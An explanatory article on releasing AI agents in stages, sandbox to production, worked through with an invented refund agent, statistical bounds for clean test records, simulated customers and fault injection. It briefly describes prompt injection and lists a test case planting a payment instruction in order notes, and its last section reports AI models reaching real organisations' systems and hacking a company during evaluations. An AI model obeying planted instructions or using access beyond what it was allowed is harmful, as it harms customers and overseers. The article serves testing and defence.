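# Staged deployment of AI agents: what sandbox tests, shadow runs and limited release show about real-world behaviour

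## What the stages are and why agents are released through them

Staged deployment puts an AI agent to work in stages, starting in an isolated copy of the workplace and ending with the agent acting on its own in the live one. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is software that the agent can operate, such as a search of the order database or a function that issues a payment. *Trustworthy agents*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. An episode is one task from request to finish, including all the agent's steps.

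A tool call is a read if it only fetches information, and a write if it changes something outside the agent, for example by making a payment, editing a record or sending a message. The tool's name isn't enough to tell which it is. A call labelled "check availability" is a write if it also reserves the item for ten minutes. A side effect is any change in the world that an action causes, including changes nobody asked for, such as the automatic email a payment system sends with every refund.

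A chatbot that gives a customer the wrong return deadline may well lose the shop that customer, but somebody still has to act on the wrong answer and may notice the mistake first. When an agent makes a wrong change to a system, the change has already happened by the time anyone looks at it. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the research on agent safety, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare how chatbots and agents are affected by prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. The attack may produce misleading text from a chatbot, but with an agent that has tools it can run unauthorised code, leak data or set off an action that nobody can reverse. They add that a small error early in an episode can cascade, since later steps build on it.

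### A refund agent

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds (all numbers here are invented). The agent receives 2,000 requests a week. Of these, 1,700 need one write action, usually a refund to a card. The other 300 need several in sequence: cancelling the unshipped part of an order, refunding the difference, booking a courier for the rest and messaging the customer. Reviewing a proposed action takes an employee 2 minutes and costs $2. A wrong refund costs the retailer $80, and a wrongly cancelled bulk shipment costs $2,000.

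On these invented figures, reviewing each request once would take about 67 hours of staff time a week and cost $4,000. Fifty wrong refunds would also cost $4,000, and so would two wrongly cancelled bulk shipments, the retailer's most expensive kind of mistake. Two such cancellations among 2,000 requests is a rate of one in a thousand, so a test of 200 episodes drawn from the same mix would most likely contain none.

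Both honest mistakes and attacks can lose money here. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar hypothetical case. An attacker takes over a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent, then moves into the agents that handle billing and refunds. More generally, the agencies say that the permissions an organisation gives an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce.

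### Where the practice comes from

Software teams released programs in steps long before agents existed. They commonly keep separate environments for development, testing, staging (a close copy of the live system) and production, and move each new version through them in order. Many first release the new version to one server or a small share of users, which they call a canary release. Engineers also mirror traffic, which means they copy live requests to the new version and throw away its replies while the old version continues to serve users.

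All of this applies to agents too, but an agent can take far more paths than anyone can test. A conventional program mostly follows paths its programmers wrote, whereas an agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) includes a staging environment in its checklist for organisations and recommends running complete, realistic workflows there. It also warns that well-tested agents still fail in production under conditions nobody anticipated during development.

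### The five stages

The first stage is the sandbox, an isolated test environment in which tools, data and users are copies or simulations. The refund agent would serve a simulated customer and pay refunds through a fake payment service. The second stage is replay, in which the new agent runs on recorded past work. The retailer might give it last month's requests and compare its choices with what the staff did.

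In shadow mode, the team runs the agent on live requests but blocks its writes, while someone or something else does the real work. The team can also send the writes to a test target, which is a disposable, non-production copy of a system. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to agents for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline in its 90-day plan, on the grounds that running the agent beside the existing process reveals missing data, fragile connections between systems and corrections that employees had been making unnoticed.

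In the limited-write stage, the agent performs real actions within caps on type, amount, number or audience. The retailer might allow individual refunds below a set sum for a small share of customers, but no cancellations. In full production, the agent handles all the work the retailer built it for. A human may still have to approve actions whose confidence score (an estimate of how likely the action is to be right) is below a set level, called the approval threshold.

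Not everyone divides the sequence the same way. Qi and colleagues recommend a pipeline "that increases autonomy and stakes", and they put replay first, ahead of any simulation. Their replay is narrower, though, because it covers only a set of known failures and near misses, which the team reruns after every change as the fastest check available. Neither replay nor a properly isolated sandbox can affect a customer, so the order of the two is a matter of convenience. I find it more questionable that the paper's table of release gates puts shadow mode and limited live traffic in a single tier. The agent can make payments with limited live traffic but not in shadow mode, and that seems to me too large a change to leave inside one gate.

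*CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents in companies, also has five levels, but it ranks agents by authority. At Level 0 the agent stays in a sandbox. At Level 1 it retrieves and summarises approved information, at Level 2 it prepares actions for a human to approve, at Level 3 it executes limited actions within defined boundaries, and at Level 4 it runs approved workflows under continuous monitoring. If a clerk approves a Level 2 agent's payments one by one, the payments are still real, so the retailer learns what happens after a real payment, but not how the agent would perform without the clerk.

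### What is real at each stage

At each stage, the team exposes the world to a little more harm in exchange for evidence that the previous stage could not provide. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) focus mainly on robots and industrial control but include tool-using agents among their examples. They argue that each stage of evaluation relaxes a different assumption, and that when moving between stages, a team should state which new assumption it is testing and which controls it has added to limit the consequences.

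They also give a rule for how far the evidence goes. List everything that a claim about deployment depends on, leaving out nothing whose failure would sink the claim by itself. Grade the evidence for each item as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The claim then gets the lowest grade on the list:

L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d on which the claim D depends.

One worked example from Singh and colleagues is an agent that does well with sandboxed tools. Its record may earn strong grades for being complete and repeatable. But if the claim is that the agent will operate safely on real accounts, and nobody has tested whether the permission controls hold there, the grade for the whole claim is absent, and thousands more sandbox episodes would not change that. Singh and colleagues say the rule limits what a reader may infer and does not give a probability of safety. The rule also depends heavily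 on an honest list, and where no standard settles what belongs on it, someone has to use judgement.

In a staged release, the rule means that a team can use a stage to support claims only about the parts of it that were real. The table compares the five stages on six things, each of which may be real or a substitute.

| Stage | Requests | Data read | Results of writes | People's reactions | Load on connected systems | Stakes |
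|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Invented or copied | Copied or simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated or none | None for customers |
| Replay | Real, but past | Recorded, with gaps | Recorded for the old actions only | Recorded, to the old actions | None | None for customers |
| Shadow mode | Real and live | Real and live | Blocked or substituted | Real, but to whoever does the work | Real for reads, missing for writes | No harm from writes; privacy risk remains |
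| Limited writes | Real, within the caps | Real | Real | Real, from a limited audience | Real, but small | Real, capped |
| Full production | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real | Real, in full |

The stakes become real at the same stage as the results of the agent's writes. Until the refund agent refunds somebody, the retailer can only approximate what its refunds will lead to, and once it does, a mistake costs $80 (in the invented figures). The earlier stages can't change this, but they can make the first real writes less likely to go badly, and the caps can limit the loss if they do.

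Not every agent should necessarily reach the last row. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a graduated autonomy that is "earned rather than granted by default", with the people in charge relaxing approval requirements once the agent's own performance data justify it. Others would stop sooner. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), on its page introducing the joint guidance, advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. *The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid, along with dismissing employees and running safety controls. Under that advice, the refund agent would never pay anyone without a human's approval. I think the disagreement is partly about the size of the payment, since an $80 refund carries much less risk than a $2,000 shipment, but a blanket rule about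 payments treats them the same.

### How tightly teams held their agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what organisations do in practice. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, then narrowed the survey to 86 systems in production or in a pilot. Of these, 68% ran at most 10 steps before a human intervened, and 47% ran fewer than 5. Human checking was part of the evaluation for 74%.

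Every question was optional, so the figures come from fewer than 86 answers. The figure on steps is based on 60 and the one on human evaluation on 31. Even random samples of those sizes would leave a range of roughly 56% to 79% for the first and 57% to 86% for the second, and this sample wasn't random. It came largely through professional networks and events for agent builders. The paper's abstract says that the 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", which is a little stronger than the survey question supports, since respondents could tick several methods and 52% ticked evaluation by another model. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed rates.

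Several of the teams interviewed had in effect stopped at an intermediate stage and put their agents into service there. One agent, which diagnoses faults in running systems, has read-only access and writes bug reports for engineers. In other cases, an agent with write access works in a sandbox, and its output must pass rule-based checks before it goes into the live system. Teams also reported releasing to their own employees first, because errors do less harm there and experts are close by. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without a predefined workflow, and it did so inside a sandbox.

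Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents made in late 2025 and early 2026. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The total includes calls that only read data, so the irreversible share of calls that change something must be higher. A Claude model classified the calls, nearly half of which came from software engineering, and Anthropic could not see any later human review.

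The same study followed users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and describes the change as a gradual build-up of trust. The figures don't show whether any of these users decided beforehand what the agent had to get right before they stopped checking.

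## Deciding in advance what each stage must show

A promotion criterion is a condition, set in advance, that the evidence must meet before the agent moves to the next stage. A team that has worked on a refund agent for months and then sees it get 298 out of 300 refunds right will probably find reasons why the other two don't count. It has less room to do so if it wrote down beforehand what makes a refund wrong and how many wrong ones it would accept.

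AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business to releasing agents automatically, recommends explicit thresholds that block a release. It suggests setting them at the agent's current performance and tightening them later. That works well for catching a new version that is worse than the old one. For a first release, the thresholds should depend on how much harm a failure would do, because the agent's current performance may be too bad for real customers.

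### Listing what the agent can change

The team should first list every write the agent can make, based on the agent's permissions rather than its job description. If the payment account also lets the agent change a customer's saved card, that write belongs on the list even though issuing refunds doesn't require it. Each entry should include the write's side effects, such as an automatic email.

For each write action, the team records whether anyone can undo it, the largest loss it could cause and who is affected, then sorts the actions from mildest to worst. The team also lists the failures that matter and, for each one, the earliest stage that could reveal it. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) similarly maps six categories of risk, including factual errors and privacy leaks, to specific types of test.

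| Write | Can the retailer undo it? | Largest loss from one mistake (invented) | Who is affected | Failure to look for | First stage that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal note | Yes | Staff time | Employees | Note on the wrong order | Sandbox |
| Courier booking | Until collection | Courier's fee | Customer, retailer | Address the customer has just changed | Shadow mode |
| Message to customer | No | A promise the retailer must keep | Customer | Wording that customers misread | Limited writes |
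| Card refund | Rarely | $80 | Retailer | Second payment after a time-out | Sandbox, if the fake payment service can time out |
| Bulk cancellation | Not once the stock has gone elsewhere | $2,000 | Business customer, retailer | Wrong one of two similar orders | Replay |

The team needs to know how many writes can go through before somebody notices, as well as the loss from one mistake, because an agent that repeats an $80 mistake 100 times overnight costs the retailer $8,000.

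Refunds and bulk cancellations need a numerical limit, but an internal note hardly does, since an employee can correct it in seconds. Suppose the retailer will accept a failure rate of 1% for single-write requests, which allows up to 17 wrong refunds and a loss of $1,360 a week. For bulk cancellations it chooses 0.1%, the rate at which the average loss per cancellation equals the $2 cost of a human review.

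### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent completes n independent cases without a failure, and call its true failure rate p. Each case goes well with probability 1 − p, so the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives −np ≈ −3, and therefore

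p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives it the same way and recommends it for samples of about 100 or more. For smaller samples, the exact formula is more accurate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives a bound of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, where the rule of three gives 15%.

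The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If an agent failed in 1% of cases, only about 5% of 300-case tests would show no failures. It doesn't mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) put the rule more memorably: after n patients without a severe drug reaction, three reactions among the next n would still be quite possible.

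Each observed failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference text for physicists, who often count rare events, gives 95% upper limits on the expected number of events of 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30 when zero, one and two are observed. Dividing these limits by the number of cases tested gives the bound on the rate.

| Cases | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
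|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

The first row applies to a Utah prescription pilot with 250 reviewed cases, if all of them were clean.

People overrate short clean records in other fields too. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. Scholz describes a request from an airline customer whose first few aircraft had passed a corrosion inspection, and suspects it wanted to drop or postpone this expensive check. He calculates that if five aircraft had passed, the 95% lower bound on the pass rate would be only about 55%. A retailer that stops reviewing refunds after a good first morning makes the same mistake.

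Reviewing 300 refunds takes 10 hours and costs $600, so the retailer can easily afford to test for 1%. But an agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 cases, and so of failing a test that allows none. If the test instead allows one failure in 475 cases, the bound is still 1%, and the same agent passes 92% of the time. The team has to choose between these two tests before the run.

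It should also set the confidence level in advance. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, mentions that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, about 70 cases without a failure would be enough to claim a failure rate below 1%.

### When there are too few cases

Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

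That is the best case. The fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers. The task becomes harder as the cars improve, because there are fewer failures to count. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommended adding simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies, and expected some uncertainty to remain even then. In testimony that RAND (2018) published, a witness proposed gradually increasing the public's exposure to autonomous vehicles as the vehicles met increasingly strict safety criteria.

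The refund agent's ordinary work is easier to test, since 300 requests arrive in about a day. Its bulk cancellations pose a problem closer to that of the cars. Bounding their failure rate at 0.1% requires 3,000 clean cases, which would take ten weeks to collect even if all 300 multi-write requests a week included a bulk cancellation. The retailer may reasonably decide to keep a human approving these cancellations instead of trying to prove the agent safe.

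A criterion such as "better than our staff" also takes many more cases to test than it might seem. Suppose the staff get 1% of refunds wrong and the agent 0.8%. The retailer would need about 12,400 cases to demonstrate the difference, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for the 11 billion miles. That is more than six weeks of all its requests. *CORE-RL* (2026), which proposes a way to certify the reliability of automated control policies, reports the same difficulty with a fixed limit, where the number of test episodes needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

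### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes independent cases, and agent tests often lack them. If a team writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 episodes, but an agent that handles one version will probably handle the other nine. In the extreme case where all ten succeed or fail together, the team has only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Live requests can also resemble each other, for example when customers send 80 refund requests in a week for the same faulty kettle. *Physical AI* lists shared setups and operators, and continuous operation, as causes of the same problem in robot trials.

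The best remedy is to spread the sample over customers, products and weeks, and to limit how many cases may share a cause. If some cases are still similar, a common correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group of similar cases and r is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 cases count as about 55 independent ones, and if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 5.5%.

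Extending a test after seeing the results causes a different error. Suppose the team plans 300 cases, sees one failure, and extends the run to 475 because one failure in 475 would also have met the limit. Either test alone has about a 5% chance of passing an agent whose true failure rate is 1%, but allowing the extension raises that chance to 7.5%. If the team responds to a second failure by extending to 630 cases, the chance is about 9%, and with unlimited extensions such an agent would eventually pass.

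One remedy is to fix the number of cases and look once. A sequential test allows the team to look after every case, because its stopping rules already account for the extra looks. In the standard version, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, the team chooses one failure rate it would call good and one it would call bad, then keeps a running score of the evidence for good over bad. With 0.1% as good, 1% as bad and a risk of about 5% for each kind of wrong decision, the score works as follows:

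- Each success adds ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.00905.
- Each failure subtracts ln(0.01/0.001), or about 2.303.
- The agent passes when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.944, and fails when it drops to −2.944.

An agent with no failures passes after 326 cases. That is 26 more than under the rule of three, because the team can check the results as often as it likes. With one failure, the agent needs 581 cases to pass, while two failures among the first 185 end the test. *Physical AI* reports that a sequential test for comparing robot policies reduced the number of trials by up to 32% without losing accuracy. The refund test compares one agent with a fixed limit, so the reduction may differ.

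Trying several versions on the same cases and keeping the best is another way of looking repeatedly. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) addresses this problem for rules that decide which answers an AI system may release without human review. Its method tests all the candidate rules together, to limit the probability of selecting one that exceeds the permitted error rate. A simple version divides the 5% among the candidates. With ten candidates, each gets 0.5% and the bound for a clean record is about 5.3/n, so each needs 530 clean cases instead of 300. The method also requires evidence from the outputs that each rule would release. For the refund agent, the error rate among all proposed refunds therefore doesn't establish the error rate among those it would pay without asking.

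An average can hide a high failure rate in one segment. If the agent makes no mistakes on the 1,700 single-write requests but fails on 2% of the 300 multi-write ones, its overall failure rate is 0.3%, which is within the limit. A random sample of 300 requests would include only about 45 multi-write ones. Even if the agent handled all of them correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for multi-write requests would be more than 6%. As an example from the roads, Kalra and Paddock note in a footnote that motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. The team should therefore draw a separate sample for each segment that matters and calculate a bound for each. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists do this with age and gender groups.

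If the team changes the agent midway, the earlier cases come from a different agent. Commonly, a failure appears after 150 cases, an engineer rewrites an instruction, the next 150 cases are clean, and the team reports 300 cases with the only known problem fixed. But the new agent has only 150 clean cases, which give a bound of 2%. Zhou points out that a model provider's update can also change behaviour with no visible change in the host application's code. The remedy is to freeze the model version, instructions, tools and permissions, give the whole set a version number, as AWS recommends, and restart the count after any change. If the provider doesn't let customers freeze the model version, the team can't be sure that all its cases come from the same agent.

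All of this assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long whenever a study records no harms. If the retailer's checks find only half of the wrong refunds, 300 apparently clean cases support a bound of 2%. Customers may also take weeks to complain, so the sheet should state how long to wait before counting a case as clean.

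Even with these repairs, the bound applies only to the test conditions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on statistical certificates of agent risk, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, including that results carry over from one setting to another.

### A criterion sheet for the refund agent

The retailer can now complete its sheet (all figures are invented). It tightens the limit for refunds from 1% to 0.5% before full production because the agent will then be paying many more customers.

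| Item | What the retailer commits to |
|---|---|
| Version | Model, instructions, tools and permissions stay fixed. Any change restarts the count at the earliest stage it could affect. |
| Failure | Wrong customer, order, amount or promise; a repeated payment; any write missing from the inventory. One wrong write fails the whole episode. |
| Checking | An employee outside the project checks every sampled case against the order record. For real writes, the retailer also waits 30 days for complaints. |
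| Samples | One for single-write and one for multi-write requests, with at most one case per customer and at most 5% from any one product fault. |
| Confidence | 95% for each sample, with a limit of 1% unless the sheet gives another. |
| Sandbox to replay | 475 different scenarios per sample, with at most one failure in each sample. The team also forces payment time-outs and sees no second payment. |
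| Replay to shadow mode | 475 past requests per sample, with at most one failure in each and no wrong bulk cancellation. |
| Shadow mode to limited writes | The sequential test above, run separately on each sample. No decision after 900 cases means no promotion. |
| Limited writes to full production: refunds | 3,000 real single-write refunds, of which at most 8 are wrong. The bound is then 0.48%, and the wrong refunds cost at most $640. |
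| Limited writes to full production: multi-write requests | 475 real episodes without bulk cancellations, with at most one failure. |
| Bulk cancellations | A human approves every one, in full production too, until the agent has proposed 3,000 without a mistake. |
| Decision | The head of customer service signs the sheet before the first run. Nobody changes a limit after seeing results from the stage it governs. |

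## Testing in a sandbox: simulated tools and simulated users

A sandbox is best for cases that nobody would try on a live system. The retailer wouldn't cut off its payment service halfway through a refund to see whether the agent pays twice, or let the agent practise on real bulk shipments. In a sandbox, the retailer can simulate both hundreds of times and restore everything afterwards. It can also test rare cases in large numbers, perhaps running thousands of bulk cancellations overnight.

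A good sandbox result is more informative when the sandbox closely resembles the workplace. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of simulated environments, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly but have done much less to measure how closely it matches the real setting.

### Copying the data and the tools

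The retailer starts with a copy of its order database. It replaces names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones, but keeps the irregularities of real records, such as split shipments and customers with two accounts. Each order must still point to the right customer and payment. If the order dates stay fixed while the current date advances, every order will eventually fall outside the return window. A script restores the copy before each episode so that one episode's refunds don't affect the next.

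The simulated tools have to keep state, so that each write changes what later reads return. After the agent refunds a kettle, the order must show the refund, and a second refund attempt must get the response the real payment service would give. A simulated tool that replies "success" to every request would hide a double refund. The same simulated tools can later serve as test targets in shadow mode.

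Documentation often leaves out how a system handles errors, so simulated tools written from it can miss that behaviour. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, simulated workplace and social media apps by probing the real ones first. They used test accounts to make both valid calls and deliberately wrong ones, for example with a missing field or contradictory settings, and recorded the replies. A language model then wrote a program for each tool that reproduced the recorded behaviour and kept state between calls.

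Researchers compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded interactions with the real tools, of which 25 had succeeded and 25 had failed. Before each comparison, they put the simulator in the state the real app had been in. The simulated tools matched the real outcome in 47 of the 50 cases (94%). Tools simulated from documentation alone matched it in only 29 (58%), rejecting 13 interactions that had succeeded and accepting 8 that had failed.

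With fifty cases from one app, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 83% to 99%. The better simulator also wrongly rejected 2 of 25 valid interactions, or 8%. If each tool call had that error rate and the errors were independent, only about 61% of six-call episodes would have no such errors. The retailer should therefore run the same comparison on its own payment, order and courier tools, and check the records they leave as well as whether each call succeeds.

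### Simulating the customers

A second language model usually plays the customer. The team gives it a goal and a few facts, for instance that the customer wants to return an air purifier and doesn't know the order number. τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, works this way, so researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep everything else the same.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with 451 people who played the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three people attempted each task, and 31 simulators attempted the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. A team relying on thevendor simulator with that highest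 rate would have seen a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, or about two-fifths fewer failures than with people. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

Differences in how people and the simulated user wrote help explain the gap. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o also used polite phrases about three times as often. In one return task, the simulated customer gave well-organized details and finished in three turns, while the person gave information only when the agent asked and took eight.

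Better instructions don't easily fix this. The researchers told one simulator to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks it became less polite, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The agent's success rates with the simulator also moved further from its success rates with people.

The retailer can't simply subtract 14 points from its sandbox result either, because the error varies with the simulator, the task and the customer. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also tried 18 of the tasks with people. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated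 runs, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five. These figures are rough, because there were only three tasks at each level of difficulty and some of the five-run failures may have been bad luck. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%).

The participants in both studies were playing a role, and people waiting for their own money may behave differently. An agent can also fail a τ-bench task by doing nothing, in which case the retailer would lose some staff time but not $80. The sandbox results should therefore separate wrong writes from unfinished work.

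Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The retailer might ask employees outside the project to play the customer in 100 of its scenarios. Even if the agent passed all 100, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 3%, so this would mainly test the simulator. If the ratio of failures with people to failures with simulated users were the same as in the τ-bench study, a sandbox bound of 1% would correspond to about 1.6% with real customers, but that ratio may not hold for an agent that rarely fails.

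### Injecting faults

Fault injection means causing errors on purpose to see how the agent copes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes a simple method of wrapping each tool in a small program that sometimes returns an error or an altered reply. To compare two versions of an agent, a team should expose both to the same faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does this by generating the faults from shared random seeds. When the fault rate is set per call, longer episodes are more likely to include a fault. At a rate of 10%, the chance of at least one fault is 10% in a one-call episode and 47% in a six-call episode.

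*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) altered 199 tool-use tasks in 22 ways, each linked to a reported software problem or a published study. Across 21 models, typos and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Errors while a tool was running, such as time-outs, reduced it by about 30 points on average, and misleading tool names or descriptions by about 40. Models often picked a tool whose name suggested it was fast or cheap, even when its description listed a higher cost. Larger models didn't consistently lose less accuracy.

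These were single-turn tasks, and the models were mostly open ones with at most 32 billion parameters, so the losses may be smaller for a current leading model. The ranking of the faults is probably more useful to the retailer than the size of the losses, since it suggests spending less effort on misspelt requests and more on time-outs and confusingly named tools. The ranking doesn't show how often each fault happens. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) draws its faults from 1,774 software repositories, but still presents the result as a stress test, not a certification, because public bug reports are a biased sample.

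*AgentRobustBench* gave a model full marks for repeating the correct call after a time-out. That is sensible for a search but would be dangerous for a refund, because the first payment may have gone through even though its confirmation never arrived. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested this kind of failure by crashing agent software after an action had taken effect, or by delivering the same request twice. Software without safeguards repeated the action 117 times in 200 such trials, while software with the full set of safeguards never repeated it.

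One of those safeguards gave each action a fixed identifier, so the receiving system could recognise a repeat and ignore it. Another made the software check with that system after a crash to see whether the action had happened. When Xu switched off this check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crash trials the software couldn't tell whether the action had taken place. A refund agent in that position might tell a customer that the money was on its way when it wasn't. Xu's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it used a small test database and only 24 constructed cases, so neither the 117 nor the zero predicts what a real payment service would do.

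Faults that produce no error message are harder for agents to catch. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected explicit errors and plausible wrong values in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable trials without a fault, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms. Telling the agent to check every result made no measurable difference.

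Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar divide in *AgentCheck*, where they recorded real tool replies and re-ran agents with altered ones. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success rate on time-outs from as low as 30% to 100%, but with out-of-date data it succeeded in only 3 or 4 cases out of 10, whatever the researchers tried. Their method sends calls to the live tools once the agent departs from the recording, so the retailer would have to redirect those calls to its fake tools.

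If the order record doesn't yet show yesterday's refund, the agent needs another source, such as the payment log, to discover the mistake. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can differ in whether the agent ever had access to the correct information. If it didn't, it may need another tool rather than new instructions.

The retailer's first set of faults might look like this (all cases are invented).

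| Case | What the sandbox does | What the final state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | Pays the refund but sends no reply | One payment |
| Failed payment | Sends no reply and pays nothing | One payment after a check, or none and a handover to staff |
| Out-of-date order | Leaves yesterday's refund off the order record | No second refund |
| Two similar bulk orders | Gives the customer two orders with nearly identical contents | The right order cancelled, or neither |
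| Courier failure | Accepts the cancellation, then rejects the courier booking | No message promising a collection |
| Planted instruction | Puts a request to pay another card in the order notes | No payment to that card |

One run of each case isn't enough. In Kraishan's trials, two runs of the same task without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. If the refund agent cancels the wrong bulk order in one run out of ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, while 30 runs will expose it about 96% of the time. These repeats don't count towards the 475 different scenarios on the criterion sheet, but they help the team find failures that occur only in some runs.

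### Checking what the agent did

To establish what the agent did, the team should compare the whole database before and after the episode and account for every difference, rather than rely on the agent's final message alone. Refunding one kettle should produce one payment of the right amount to the right card, a changed order line and the automatic email. Any other change is a failure, even if the customer got the money. The team should then check the agent's message against the records, because telling the customer $60 after refunding $40 is also a mistake.

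τ-bench uses a similar double check. As Seshadri and colleagues describe it, the final database must match the expected one, and the agent's replies must contain all the required information. The record of what happened should come from the simulated payment service, as in Xu's experiment, since the agent's own log can miss a payment whose confirmation never arrived.

An automatic check can still be wrong. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The people weren't always right either. A customer who is told that a refund has gone through has little reason to doubt it, even if the database doesn't show one. After a trial run, the retailer should have someone read all the failures and a sample of the passes, then correct the check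 before the run whose results it will use.

### Testing the isolation

A team also has to test whether its sandbox is actually isolated. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained access to three organisations' real systems during tests, in a misconfigured environment that the company had believed was offline. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked another company during testing (Fortune, 2026).

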